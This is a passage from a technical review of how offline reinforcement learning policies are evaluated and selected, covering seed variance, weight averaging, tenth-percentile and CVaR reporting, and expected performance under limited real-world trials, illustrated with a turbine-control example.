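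Averaging mattered less when training ran to the end of the full schedule. By default, the learning rate fell steadily to zero, and with 900 training episodes most of the final policies matched the expert with or without averaging. Averaging mattered more when training stopped early or the learning rate stayed constant. In transformer runs with 500 episodes and a constant learning rate, the final policy scored 0.60 without averaging and 0.97 with it. Averaging could not make up for missing data. With only 100 episodes and the usual decay, the feed-forward network's final score was 0.80 without averaging and 0.83 with it.

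*Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) reports that the scores of cloned policies varied unexpectedly, even when the learning rate decayed to zero. One suspected cause was that the training batches sampled the demonstrations unevenly, and a buffer that mixed the data better made learning more stable.

Averaging works poorly if it skips most updates. When Block and colleagues added only every twentieth update to the average, the feed-forward network's gap rose to 0.37, and when they added only every hundredth, the averaged policy never became good. Each addition changes the average only slightly, so after too few additions it still consists largely of weights from early in training.

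Engineers who saved only occasional checkpoints can instead take a plain average of some late ones. *SeWA* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that learns which checkpoints to include. In tests that included behaviour cloning, averaging a few selected checkpoints matched or beat methods that averaged many times more. The paper's theorems limit the difference between training loss and held-out loss. The problem in the Walker2d experiments was different, because held-out loss was already low.

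Either kind of average would also simplify selection. The turbine engineers could replace each run's fifty checkpoints with one averaged policy, which would reduce their candidates from 5,000 to 100. They would still have to choose between settings and seeds.

The same mechanism applies to language models, which also feed their output back in as input, one word fragment at a time. Block and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and had it complete the same story openings after each of many consecutive updates. Late in training, the completion changed from one update to the next for 53% of the openings. With averaged weights, it changed for 1.1%. These figures measure how often the text changed, not whether it became worse.

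### Initial weights and update noise

Differences between seeds could come from the initial weights or the order of the data. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary one source while holding the other fixed. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* notes that for a pretrained network, the seed may affect only the sampling order and other noise.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how much the return varies after a single update in three algorithms that learn online by trial and error. They collected 600 policies from different runs and checkpoints and made 1,000 copies of each. They gave every copy one update from a different random batch, so the copies of a policy differed only in that update, and ran each copy in a deterministic simulator. For some policies, up to about 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half of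 the most common return among the updated copies.

Policies with the same average return differed widely in how often this happened. A failing copy usually earned rewards at the same rate as a successful one until it suddenly made a misstep and then fell or got stuck. In one Hopper example, the fragile policy had a faster but less steady gait than a robust policy with a similar return. A single test score from one checkpoint can't show this difference in robustness.

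Rahn and colleagues also blended the weights of pairs of policies in different proportions. Blends of policies from the same run almost always performed reasonably, even when more than 100,000 updates separated the two policies. Blends of policies from different runs often failed badly. This helps explain why averaging within a run works, and it suggests that the turbine engineers should not average the weights of networks trained with different seeds. They could average the networks' actions instead, which doesn't require compatible weights, but the average of two good actions can be a bad one.

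The runs in that experiment had different initial weights and different data, so the experiment does not show which caused their results to differ. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) tested the effect of initial weights in online control. Pairs of runs shared their initial weights and earliest experience, but all later randomness was independent. Results within a pair were almost uncorrelated, which contradicts the idea that some initial weights are lucky. On some tasks, a few runs that failed to learn anything caused most of the variance.

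Initial weights can produce large differences on their own. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied one source of randomness at a time. Runs with every source fixed were identical, but runs that differed only in their initial weights varied greatly, as did runs that differed only in which past experiences each batch contained. Varying the batches produced the highest variance in best score, though not the highest relative to average score.

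Any small difference between two training runs may eventually grow until the runs differ as much as if all their random choices had been different. In supervised learning, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined initial weights, data order and random changes to the training images. In full-length training, varying any one of these produced as much variance as varying all three, whereas fixing two would have removed two thirds of the variance if the three contributed separately and equally. In short runs, slightly changing one initial weight made two networks disagree on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions.

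It may therefore be impossible to say what share of the spread between seeds comes from initial weights. Fixing every random choice lets the engineers reproduce one policy exactly, which helps them find faults in the code, but it doesn't make training more reliable, and the policy they reproduce may still be a bad one.

The point at which runs separate may matter more. This would fit Töpperwien and colleagues' finding that seeds restarted from a shared checkpoint differed only slightly, although their experiment doesn't prove that the shared history was the reason.

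A more complete test would combine every initialisation with every data order. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) did this for text classifiers, using a grid with one row per set of initial weights and one column per data order. A similar grid for offline reinforcement learning would show whether any initialisation does well across all data orders. None of the experiments above ran this test for a policy trained on a fixed log.

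### Value functions that learn from their own predictions

In behaviour cloning, the targets are the logged actions, which never change. Value-based methods such as fitted Q evaluation compute their targets partly from their own predictions, so an error can grow during training, before anyone runs the policy.

Suppose the value function is a single weight multiplied by a feature of the state and action, and the feature is always 1 on the logged rows. If the feature is 1.2 for the next state and the action the candidate policy takes there, each regression multiplies any error in the weight by γ × 1.2. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 1.188, so the error grows about 31-fold over 20 regressions. If the feature for the next state and action were 0.9 instead, the factor would be 0.891 and the error would shrink.

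In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) derived the general version, in which a matrix replaces the ratio between the two features. They then tested whether good features prevent the problem. For six simulated tasks, they trained a policy online and took the features from the last hidden layer of its value network, so the features already suited the task. Their log combined a million steps from the policy they wanted to evaluate with data from random or weaker policies.

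Adding data usually made the estimates worse. The same was true of a related method that solves for the value function directly instead of in rounds. On Hopper, where the true values averaged about 321, its typical error rose from 2.2 to 16.9 when the log also included two million random steps.

Wang and colleagues also compared the target policy with weaker ones, using fitted Q evaluation and a million added steps from the weaker policy. In 19 of 24 comparisons, the typical error was larger than the difference between the two policies' values, and in nine of them it exceeded 1,000. These results were optimistic in one respect, because they chose the regularisation strength using the true values.

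Minibatch noise did not contribute to this failure, since each regression had an exact solution. The engineers could therefore remove all update noise from a value-based method and still get a bad value function. Larger batches and averaged weights reduce update noise, so they don't address this failure.

Practitioners do use averaging inside value-based training, but they use it to keep the training targets from changing too quickly. The predictions for those targets come from a target network, which is a slowly averaged copy of the value network, or sometimes of the policy as well. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) uses target networks and also introduces the policy's training objective gradually. The objective reaches full strength only after about 23,000 updates, because the value function is inaccurate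 early in training and could mislead the policy.

Averaging weights within the targets does not always help. *Echo* (2026), which learns control from images and collects new data as it trains, uses an auxiliary policy to choose the next action in its value targets. Averaging this policy's weights raised the final return by 210 on Hopper and 369 on Ant, but lowered it by 687 on Walker, where returns also varied more across seeds.

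Small differences can also grow when training doesn't use a value function. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved the answers that a language model wrote during online reinforcement learning, along with their rewards. They then repeated the same updates on the saved answers, in the same order and from the same starting model. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems improved at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100, whereas perfectly reproducible arithmetic would have recreated the original run.

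Sheng and colleagues attribute the problem to a term that subtracts the average reward. On a model's own answers, this term has no effect on average. Once the replayed model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, the term pushes it further away, and the difference grows with each update. Training the model simply to imitate the saved answers (cloning) pulls it back towards the model that wrote them, and this kept average accuracy within about one percentage point of the original run on four benchmarks. Cloning can correct small differences during training, though the resulting policy may amplify them when it runs.

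The Walker2d results therefore apply only in part to offline value-based methods. The feedback loop between policy and plant is the same whichever algorithm trained the policy, and the single-update experiments found similar fragility in online algorithms that use value functions. But averaging late weights helps only if they oscillate around a good policy. If errors in the value function steadily pull the policy away from good behaviour, the average drifts too. The late drops that Fujimoto and Gu saw in TD3+BC could have either cause. Researchers with a simulator could check by averaging the weights over the last part of a run and testing the resulting policy. Good performance would suggest oscillation, while performance as bad as that of the worst checkpoints would suggest drift.

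## Reporting a low percentile instead of an average

Engineers who can't tell which of their trained policies is good need to know how bad an unlucky one would be. An average over training runs doesn't show this. In 2020, Swazinna and colleagues therefore reported the tenth percentile, the score that 90% of the trained policies exceed.

### Why one bad draw matters

If using a log to select a policy is little better than choosing at random, the turbine engineers are in effect drawing one policy at random from those that training could have produced with different seeds and stopping points. A researcher can average results over ten seeds, but the plant runs only one policy, and the engineers find out how good it is only after it controls the valves.

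Besides random choice, the argument for the tenth percentile requires that losses matter more than gains of the same size. An engineer who only wants the highest expected return should still compare averages, because the average is the expected return of a random draw. On a turbine, losses often matter more, because the old controller already works. A good new policy saves some fuel, while a bad one can damage the machine before anyone switches it off. Swazinna's doctoral thesis, *Policy Regularization for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives this reason explicitly: practitioners often care more about avoiding a loss of performance than about gaining some.

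An operator with 200 turbines can reasonably use the average to estimate the fleet's total return if each turbine gets a separately trained policy, because good and bad draws largely cancel out. If all 200 get the same policy, one bad draw affects the whole fleet.

### Pooling policies from the end of training

The protocol has four steps:

1. Train the algorithm on one log with several seeds, for a number of updates fixed in advance.
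2. During the last 10% of training, regularly test the current policy in the simulator, averaging its return over ten episodes of 100 steps.
3. Pool these averages over all seeds.
4. Report the tenth percentile of the pool.

The pool reflects variation between seeds and between late checkpoints. It mostly leaves out variation between episodes, because each value is an average over ten episodes. A policy that fails in one episode out of twenty can therefore still look good. The protocol also requires a simulator, so the turbine engineers can't calculate the figure for their own plant. They can only use published figures to decide which algorithm to train.

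The average and the tenth percentile can rank two algorithms in opposite orders. Suppose a researcher pools 100 policies from each:

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 80 policies score 100, 20 score 20 | 50 policies score 80, 50 score 70 |
| Average | 84 | 75 |
| Tenth percentile | 20 | 70 |

If the old controller scores 65, every policy from B improves on it. A policy picked at random from A has an 80% chance of gaining 35 points and a 20% chance of losing 45. An engineer who counts losses three times as heavily as gains would value A at 0.8 × 35 − 3 × 0.2 × 45 = 1 and B at 10, and choose B. An engineer who counts them equally would value A at 19 and choose A.

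### MOOSE and the 16 logs

Swazinna and colleagues introduced the protocol together with an algorithm called MOOSE (model-based offline policy search with ensembles). They wanted to avoid value functions, which they considered a source of unstable training. MOOSE instead learns a simulator of the plant from the log and improves the policy inside it:

1. It trains four networks, called transition models, to predict the next state from the current state and action.
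2. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the logged states and actions. The reconstruction error is small for familiar combinations and large for unfamiliar ones.
3. It runs the policy inside the transition models for 100 steps, starting from logged states. The estimated return R̂ is halfway between the average over the four models and the lowest of the four.
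4. It adjusts the policy to increase λR̂ − (1 − λ)P, where P is the total reconstruction error along the way, and repeats steps 3 and 4.

The penalty P is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the models by moving to states where they predict unrealistically high rewards. Swazinna and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which gives 99% of the weight to staying close to the log. They had no way to tune it offline and considered a cautious choice the only workable one.

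The main test used the Industrial Benchmark. Its reward at each step is −c − 3f, where c is consumption and f is fatigue. Both depend partly on hidden processes and on past states, so researchers usually give a policy the six visible variables from each of the last 30 steps, for a total of 180 numbers.

There are 16 logs of 100,000 rows each, and three controllers produced 15 of them. The bad controller drives all three control settings towards 100, the mediocre one drives them towards 25, and the optimised one follows a short formula that a genetic algorithm found. Each controller produced five logs, one each with random actions 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. The sixteenth log consists entirely of random actions.

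Swazinna and colleagues compared MOOSE with BRAC, BEAR and BCQ, three earlier methods that learn a value function and keep the policy close to the logged actions. With ten seeds, MOOSE had the best tenth percentile on 14 of the 16 logs. The table shows six of them, including both of its defeats (scores closer to zero are better):

| Controller and share of random actions | BRAC | BEAR | BCQ | MOOSE |
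|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, 0% | −266.4 | −322.4 | −313.2 | −322.4 |
| Bad, 60% | −190.2 | −98.3 | −137.5 | −90.3 |
| Mediocre, 0% | −114.3 | −111.7 | −103.3 | −83.0 |
| Mediocre, 40% | −112.1 | −123.7 | −72.7 | −75.1 |
| Mediocre, 80% | −101.1 | −99.8 | −106.7 | −68.7 |
| Optimised, 0% | −113.4 | −60.5 | −60.1 | −59.7 |

MOOSE's loss in the first row makes sense, because a policy that stays close to a log of purely bad control will also be bad. Some of its wins were very small, such as −77.07 against BCQ's −77.14 on the mediocre log with 20% random actions. On three simulated robots, MOOSE scored best on Hopper and Walker2d but lost to BRAC and BCQ on Swimmer.

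The same team designed the measure and the winning algorithm, MOOSE, but its lead probably doesn't depend on the measure alone. In the training curves the paper highlights for the Industrial Benchmark, MOOSE also reached better averages, with less variation.

MOOSE's smoothness may come partly from its shorter test window. On the Industrial Benchmark, MOOSE trained for 1,000 policy updates and the other three methods for 10,000, so the last 10% of training covers 100 updates for MOOSE and 1,000 for the others. A policy has less opportunity to change in 100 updates. The smoothness is an advantage for someone who has to stop at an arbitrary point near the end, but it doesn't show that MOOSE's seeds agree with one another.

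### Nine algorithms and one strange entry

In 2022, Swazinna and colleagues used the protocol to compare nine algorithms on the same 16 logs, this time with five seeds. They ran CQL, TD3+BC, MOPO and MOReL themselves and took the results for BRAC, BEAR, BCQ, MOOSE and the newer WSBC from earlier papers. MOPO and MOReL are hybrids, which use a transition model to generate extra data for a method with a value function.

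*Behavior Constraining in Weight Space for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues, 2021) introduced WSBC, which first trains a small network to copy the logged actions. It then searches for better policies with a swarm of 200 candidates, keeping each weight within a fixed distance of its value in the copy. It scores each candidate by its predicted return in four transition models, using the most pessimistic model's prediction at each step.

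WSBC had the best tenth percentile on 11 logs, MOOSE and MOPO on two each, and CQL on one. (The comparison's text mentions only one win for MOPO, but its table also shows MOPO beating WSBC on the bad log with 20% random actions, with −110 against −118.) MOReL scored about −327 on all 13 logs that contained random actions, because its policies drove the control settings to the edge of their range, where the logs mostly had no data.

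One of WSBC's results on the mediocre logs is very different from the rest:

| Share of random actions | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSBC | −71.1 | −68.5 | −68.9 | −243 | −62.9 | −63.8 |
| MOOSE | −83.3 | −76.6 | −75.0 | −71.1 | −69.7 | −64.1 |

The figure of −243 first appeared in the 2021 paper on WSBC, with a standard error of 1 and no explanation. In his thesis, Swazinna calls it an "underperforming outlier" but doesn't give a cause either. He treats it as real, since he lists this log as one on which WSBC did worse than the controller that produced the data, so a misprint is less likely.

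The small standard error suggests that all five WSBC runs failed in nearly the same way. According to the thesis, WSBC ran for 100 iterations with five seeds, so the last 10% would contain 50 policies if the researchers tested one per iteration. If one seed had scored −243 and the other four about −66, the researchers' formula would give a standard error of about 17. The paper reports a standard error of 1, and the thesis reports 0.1.

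A shared cause would explain this. For example, WSBC keeps the candidate with the highest predicted return, so an error in the transition models that inflated a bad policy's predicted return could have led WSBC to choose that policy in every run. Neither the paper nor the thesis tests this explanation.

If all the runs did fail, the average would have been about as bad as the tenth percentile, so it would have shown the failure too. But WSBC did well on logs with 40% and 80% random actions and failed at 60%, and nobody could have predicted that failure from the neighbouring logs, however many seeds they ran. The engineers have only one log, and they can't tell from published results whether a method will fail on it.

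### How much a pool of policies can tell

A pool of 1,000 policies from ten seeds contains much less information than 1,000 independent policies, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other. Swazinna and colleagues acknowledge this in the appendix of their 2020 paper, but they still treated the pooled scores as independent and normally distributed when they calculated the standard error of the tenth percentile. They multiplied the standard error of the mean by 1.7, which is the correct factor under those assumptions.

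The turbine simulator example from earlier shows how much this can understate the uncertainty. Scores there had a variance of 200 between seeds and 250 between checkpoints of the same seed. With ten seeds and 100 checkpoints each, the standard errors of the mean are:

- treating all 1,000 policies as independent: √(450/1,000) = 0.67
- taking the seeds into account: √(200/10 + 250/1,000) = 4.5

The 1,000 policies provide only about as much information as 22 independent ones (450/20.25). Testing more checkpoints would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only ten seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, also warns against using variation between checkpoints in place of variation between seeds to decide how many runs a comparison needs.

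Published figures for the same algorithms and logs also differ by more than their standard errors suggest. On the mediocre log with 40% random actions, BRAC's tenth percentile is −112.1 ± 1.8 in the 2020 paper and −90.8 ± 1 in the row that the 2022 comparison copied from a later version of that paper. BCQ's score on the log with 80% random actions changed from −106.7 ± 2.4 to −125 ± 4. The papers don't explain the changes, which may come from different seeds or from changes in the code. MOOSE's own scores on the mediocre and optimised logs changed by about one point at most, which supports the claim that it is more robust than the other methods. (The number of seeds is also uncertain, because the thesis reprints the 2020 figures but attributes them to five seeds instead of ten.)

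Rare failures are harder still to measure. If a share p of runs fails completely, the probability that n independent runs include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives the number of seeds needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

| Share of runs that fail | No failure in five seeds | No failure in ten seeds | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
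| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

With only five seeds, the estimated tenth percentile can be far too low or far too high. Suppose 5% of an algorithm's runs fail and score 20, and all the others score 100. The true tenth percentile is 100. But one failed run is a fifth of the results in a five-seed experiment, which is enough to lower the estimate to 20. At least one run fails in 23% of such experiments. If 15% of runs fail instead, the true tenth percentile is 20, but 44% of five-seed experiments include no failures and give an estimate of 100.

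Even if a method succeeds on every seed tested, it could still fail on a new one. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained each variant of its method with 50 seeds. For variants that succeeded on all 50, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of success on a new seed was 92.9% to 100%. Calculated the same way, the lower limit is 72% after ten successes out of ten and 57% after five out of five.

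Agreement among a few runs can also be a coincidence. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two of them, the first three runs happened to agree and gave a narrow confidence interval, but the next 17 runs contradicted it.

Comparing low percentiles takes more runs than comparing averages. Given the variation between runs measured in *What Broke & Why*, it takes 16 seeds per method to show that one method's average success rate is 5 percentage points higher than another's, 44 to show a 3-point difference, and 99 to show a 2-point difference. For normally distributed scores with one policy per run, the tenth percentile is 1.7 times as uncertain as the average, so the same precision requires about 2.9 times as many seeds. Showing a 5-point difference in the tenth percentile would therefore take about 47 seeds per method.

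### If the choice isn't random

The tenth percentile describes the risk of a randomly drawn policy. In the experiments described earlier, selecting a policy using logs ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance, so the risk of the policy that engineers deploy may be higher or lower.

If selection works, the tenth percentile of all trained policies is too pessimistic. 20% of algorithm A's policies fail. Suppose fitted Q evaluation rejects most of the failures, so that the policy it selects fails only 8% of the time. The tenth percentile of the selected policies is then 100, and A becomes the better choice by this measure too. The selection method only has to reduce the failure rate from 20% to below 10%, which it can do without finding the best policy.

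The tenth percentile is too optimistic if the selection method favours policies with overestimated values. Suppose 5% of an algorithm's policies fail, and these differ most from the logged behaviour and have the most inflated estimates. The tenth percentile would still look excellent, but an engineer who picks the policy with the highest estimate might choose a failing one 40% of the time, compared with 5% if they chose at random.

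Researchers could measure the risk after selection directly by training a complete candidate set, choosing one policy using only the log, and recording its true return in the simulator. They would repeat this many times with new seeds and report the tenth percentile of the chosen policies' returns. Each repetition would produce only one score, so this would take far more computation than the original protocol. If the engineers could try a few policies on the plant before choosing, each repetition would have to include those trials.

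The protocol also holds the algorithm's settings fixed, although engineers who can't select a policy from the log can't tune the settings reliably either. In his thesis, Swazinna trained MOPO with 26 values of its penalty for uncertain predictions, from 0 to 2.5, on three of the Industrial Benchmark logs. Returns rose and fell erratically from one value to the next, although he had expected them to change gradually. A tenth percentile calculated at the default value of 1 leaves out this variation. Omi and colleagues found that settings usually matter more than seeds, so the percentile may leave out more risk than it measures.

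Omi and colleagues did nearly the opposite in their own comparison. For each algorithm and dataset, they took the setting at the 95th percentile of performance and trained it with five seeds. This estimates how well an algorithm can perform after good tuning, but such tuning requires a simulator or trials on the plant.

### Other ways to summarise the runs

The tenth percentile says nothing about how bad the worst tenth is. Suppose algorithm C produces 92 policies that score 100 and eight that damage the turbine and score −200. Its tenth percentile is 100, the best of the three algorithms:

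| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **84** | 75 | 76 |
| Tenth percentile | 20 | 70 | **100** |
| Average of the worst tenth | 20 | **70** | −140 |
| Interquartile mean | **100** | 75 | **100** |
| Share of policies better than the old controller (65) | 80% | **100%** | 92% |

The average of the worst tenth is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Laroche and colleagues used it in work on safe policy improvement, which aims to learn a policy that is unlikely to do worse than the old controller. CVaR reflects algorithm C's disasters, but it depends only on the worst results, which are rare, so it is hard to estimate from few runs. With five seeds and one policy per seed, the average of the worst fifth is the score of the worst run.

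Chan and colleagues apply CVaR separately to runs, to episodes of a fixed policy and to changes during training. One of their measures uses the drawdown, or how far the current score has fallen below the run's highest score so far. If a run's checkpoints score 60, 95, 90 and 30, the drawdown at the last one is 65 points. When they tested online algorithms, the ones with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

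Separate measures are useful because a pooled percentile doesn't show where the bad policies came from. Algorithm A's 20 failures could be all ten checkpoints from two of the ten seeds, or two of the ten checkpoints from every seed. Averaging the weights late in training may help if every seed has occasional bad checkpoints, but it probably won't if two seeds failed from the start. In that case, the researcher has in effect observed only two failures among ten runs.

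Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean in 2021 for a different purpose, comparing algorithms across many tasks with few runs. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so one extreme run can't decide the comparison. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several well-known improvements on a set of Atari games disappeared or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for statistical uncertainty. But an algorithm can fail in almost a quarter of its runs without affecting its interquartile mean, so the measure is a poor guide for deploying a single policy.

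Omi and colleagues report the interquartile mean alongside the optimality gap, another of the measures that Agarwal and colleagues recommended. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target:

OG = average of max(target − score, 0)

Omi and colleagues use expert performance as the target. With a target of 100, the gaps are 16 for A, 25 for B and 24 for C. This ranking matches the ranking by average because no policy exceeds the target. If the target is the old controller's score of 65, the gaps are 9 for A, 0 for B and about 21 for C. The measure then counts only losses relative to the old controller and weights each by its size.

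*Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) takes the opposite approach to Swazinna and colleagues. It scores algorithms by a top-K measure, based on their best runs, and treats very large deviations between seeds as faults rather than ordinary noise. This makes sense for researchers who can recognise a failed run and repeat it, but the turbine engineers can't do that because a failed run may look normal in the log.

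Several works recommend or use measures of bad outcomes, though mostly outside offline learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises reporting worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on the measures of Chan and colleagues to compare reward functions for agents that defend computer networks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the worst run, the average of the worst fifth, and the share of runs that score at least 0.9. The share of runs that reach a threshold is easy to interpret, and the turbine engineers could use the old controller's return as the threshold.

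A lower confidence bound can make any of these figures more cautious, but a bound on the average doesn't show how low individual policies score. If a researcher trains algorithm A with ten seeds and one policy per seed, the average of 84 has a standard error of about 10, and an approximate 95% interval starts at 64. With 1,000 seeds, it starts at 82. The bound rises because the researcher knows the average more precisely, even though a fifth of the policies still score 20.

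A lower bound on the tenth percentile is more useful to someone who will deploy one policy. The simplest such bound is the worst score among n independent runs, which is at or below the true tenth percentile with a probability of at least 1 − 0.9ⁿ, whatever the distribution of scores. Reaching 95% confidence takes 29 runs. With ten runs the guaranteed confidence is only 65%, and with five it is 41%.

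## Counting the real trials behind a reported result

Most published scores for offline algorithms come from settings tuned in a simulator. The turbine engineers would have to run each of those tuning trials on their plant, so they need to know how many trials went into a score. Papers often omit this number, but researchers have developed ways to estimate how well an algorithm does with one, two or a hundred trials.

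### Tuning in the simulator

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, distinguish four problems that researchers call offline reinforcement learning:

| Problem | What the engineers may do |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Train one policy on the log and deploy it unchanged |
| Selection before deployment | Train several policies, try them a limited number of times, and deploy the best |
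| Selection after deployment | Train several policies, deploy one, and switch between them as results come in |
| Offline-to-online | Train one policy on the log, then continue training it on the plant |

According to Jackson and colleagues, many offline learning papers in effect choose a policy before deployment. The amount of tuning varies between papers, so a higher score may reflect more trials rather than a better algorithm.

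Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, had already objected that many papers do not state how many settings they tried. Omi and colleagues found similar gaps when they looked for the number of policies trained in each of eight earlier large studies of offline learning. They had to reconstruct the number from the experimental settings for five of the studies, and they list it as unreported for two more.

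Some researchers tune on a few tasks and apply the chosen settings to similar ones. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tuned its method on two tasks from each group, with four seeds. The search was deliberately small, with two values for one setting and three for another. Trying every combination of just these two settings would still take 48 training runs per group. The turbine engineers could do the same if they have a similar turbine where trials are possible.

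### The same algorithms without trials

In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) directly compare tuning with and without a simulator. They trained policies inside a learned model of the environment, using three combinations of settings and five seeds for each. Their main results report the combination that performed best in the simulator, which requires training 15 policies per dataset. They describe such limited online tuning as the most common practice for algorithms that learn a model. They also chose a combination offline, using a rule based on the size and stability of the value estimates during training, and then trained it again with five seeds.

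| Total score | Chosen in the simulator | Chosen offline |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking robots, 12 datasets | 826.2 | 785.5 |
| Maze navigation, 6 datasets | 67.0 | 37.8 |

Choosing offline lowered the score by 5% on the robots and 44% in the mazes. Some of this loss is probably selection bias, since the online scores come from the same runs used to pick the winner, while the offline choice was retrained and scored on new runs. New runs can also score higher by luck. On four of the robot datasets, the offline choice scored higher than the online one, which could not have happened without the retraining. Choosing among three combinations is much easier than choosing among the turbine engineers' 5,000 policies.

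Offline selection changed the ranking of algorithms in NeoRL, a benchmark whose logs come from cautious controllers that explore little. In the NeurIPS 2022 version of *NeoRL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for skipping validation on logged data. In their experience with real systems, a team trains many policies but can deploy only one or two. They therefore selected policies for seven algorithms twice, once using the simulator and once using a separate test log. The table gives average ranks over 52 tasks, where 1 is the best of ten entries. The working policy is the controller that produced the log, without added noise.

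| Selection by | Conservative Q-learning | Behaviour cloning | Working policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 2.19 | 5.04 | 4.88 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 4.35 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 4.60 | 3.77 | 3.69 |

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) was clearly the best algorithm when the researchers used the simulator to choose settings. Without the simulator, it did worse on average than copying the old controller or leaving that controller running. With the simulator, the researchers picked the settings with the best average over three seeds, but offline they picked a single policy, so an unlucky seed could also lower its score.

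In an earlier version of the benchmark, *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) found that offline selection did worse than random choice on the simulated robot Walker2d. They ranked policies by fitted Q evaluation and scored them from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. Over nine datasets, the top-ranked policy scored 0.09 on average, while a random choice would have scored 0.43. The best of the five top-ranked policies averaged only 0.33. The candidates came from several algorithms and the logs contained little exploration, so the estimates probably favoured policies whose behaviour was far from the data.

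### Seeds multiply the trials

Each setting needs several seeds for a fair comparison, because one lucky run can make a poor setting look good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained an online algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. The paper also criticised studies that averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate the number of seeds needed to compare two algorithms, and warns that the calculated error rates can be wrong if the scores violate the assumptions of the statistical tests.

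Offline studies often use few seeds too. Rigter and colleagues used five. Qin and colleagues used three, and estimated in their 2022 paper that one more would take over 7,000 hours of GPU time. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, concludes that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and environment. An engineer testing 20 combinations of settings on the plant, with five seeds each, would need to try 100 policies.

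### Expected online performance

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov propose reporting a score for every possible number of trials. Suppose a researcher has trained N policies and measured their true values in a simulator. An engineer may try B of them, picked at random, and keep the best. The expected online performance is the average value of the policy the engineer keeps. With the values in ascending order, v₁ to v_N, it is

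Σ vᵢ [(i/N)^B − ((i−1)/N)^B]

The bracket is the probability that the i-th policy is the best of those tried. All B picks fall among the lowest i policies with probability (i/N)^B. Subtracting the probability that they all fall among the lowest i − 1 leaves the cases where policy i is picked.

For example, suppose four turbine controllers have values of 20, 40, 60 and 80:

| Value | Probability of being kept, one trial | Probability of being kept, two trials |
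|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 40 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 60 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| 80 | 1/4 | 7/16 |
| Expected score | 50 | 62.5 |

A paper that tuned in the simulator would report 80. (The formula as printed in the 2022 paper has an extra factor of 1/N, which would turn the 50 into 12.5.)

The formula allows the engineer to pick the same policy twice. If the two picks must differ, the expected score is 66.7 instead of 62.5. With many policies and few trials, the difference is negligible.

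The calculation needs no training beyond the search researchers already run, so they could add it to any paper with almost no extra work. It assumes that the engineer picks policies at random and that a trial reveals a policy's true value. To study a different way of picking, researchers must repeat the whole search and selection several times and average the results.

### Where behaviour cloning wins

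Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the measure to scores that Qin and colleagues had published. These are the results on one task with the simulated robot Hopper:

| Algorithm (settings tried) | 1 trial | 2 trials | 4 trials | 8 trials | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (3) | **1,794** | **2,057** | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL (30) | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | **2,391** | **2,832** |
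| PLAS (15) | 1,475 | 1,833 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| CRR (12) | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN (12) | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

PLAS and CRR are offline algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged actions, and BREMEN learns a model of the environment. CQL would look best if only the last column were reported. But behaviour cloning is ahead for up to four trials, because its final score of 2,179 after three trials is higher than CQL's 2,161 after four. The order of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between four and eight trials.

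Cloning's lead starts small, at 21 points with one trial, and part of it may come from the short list of settings. Three sensible settings can average better than 30 that include some bad ones, even if both algorithms are equally easy to tune.

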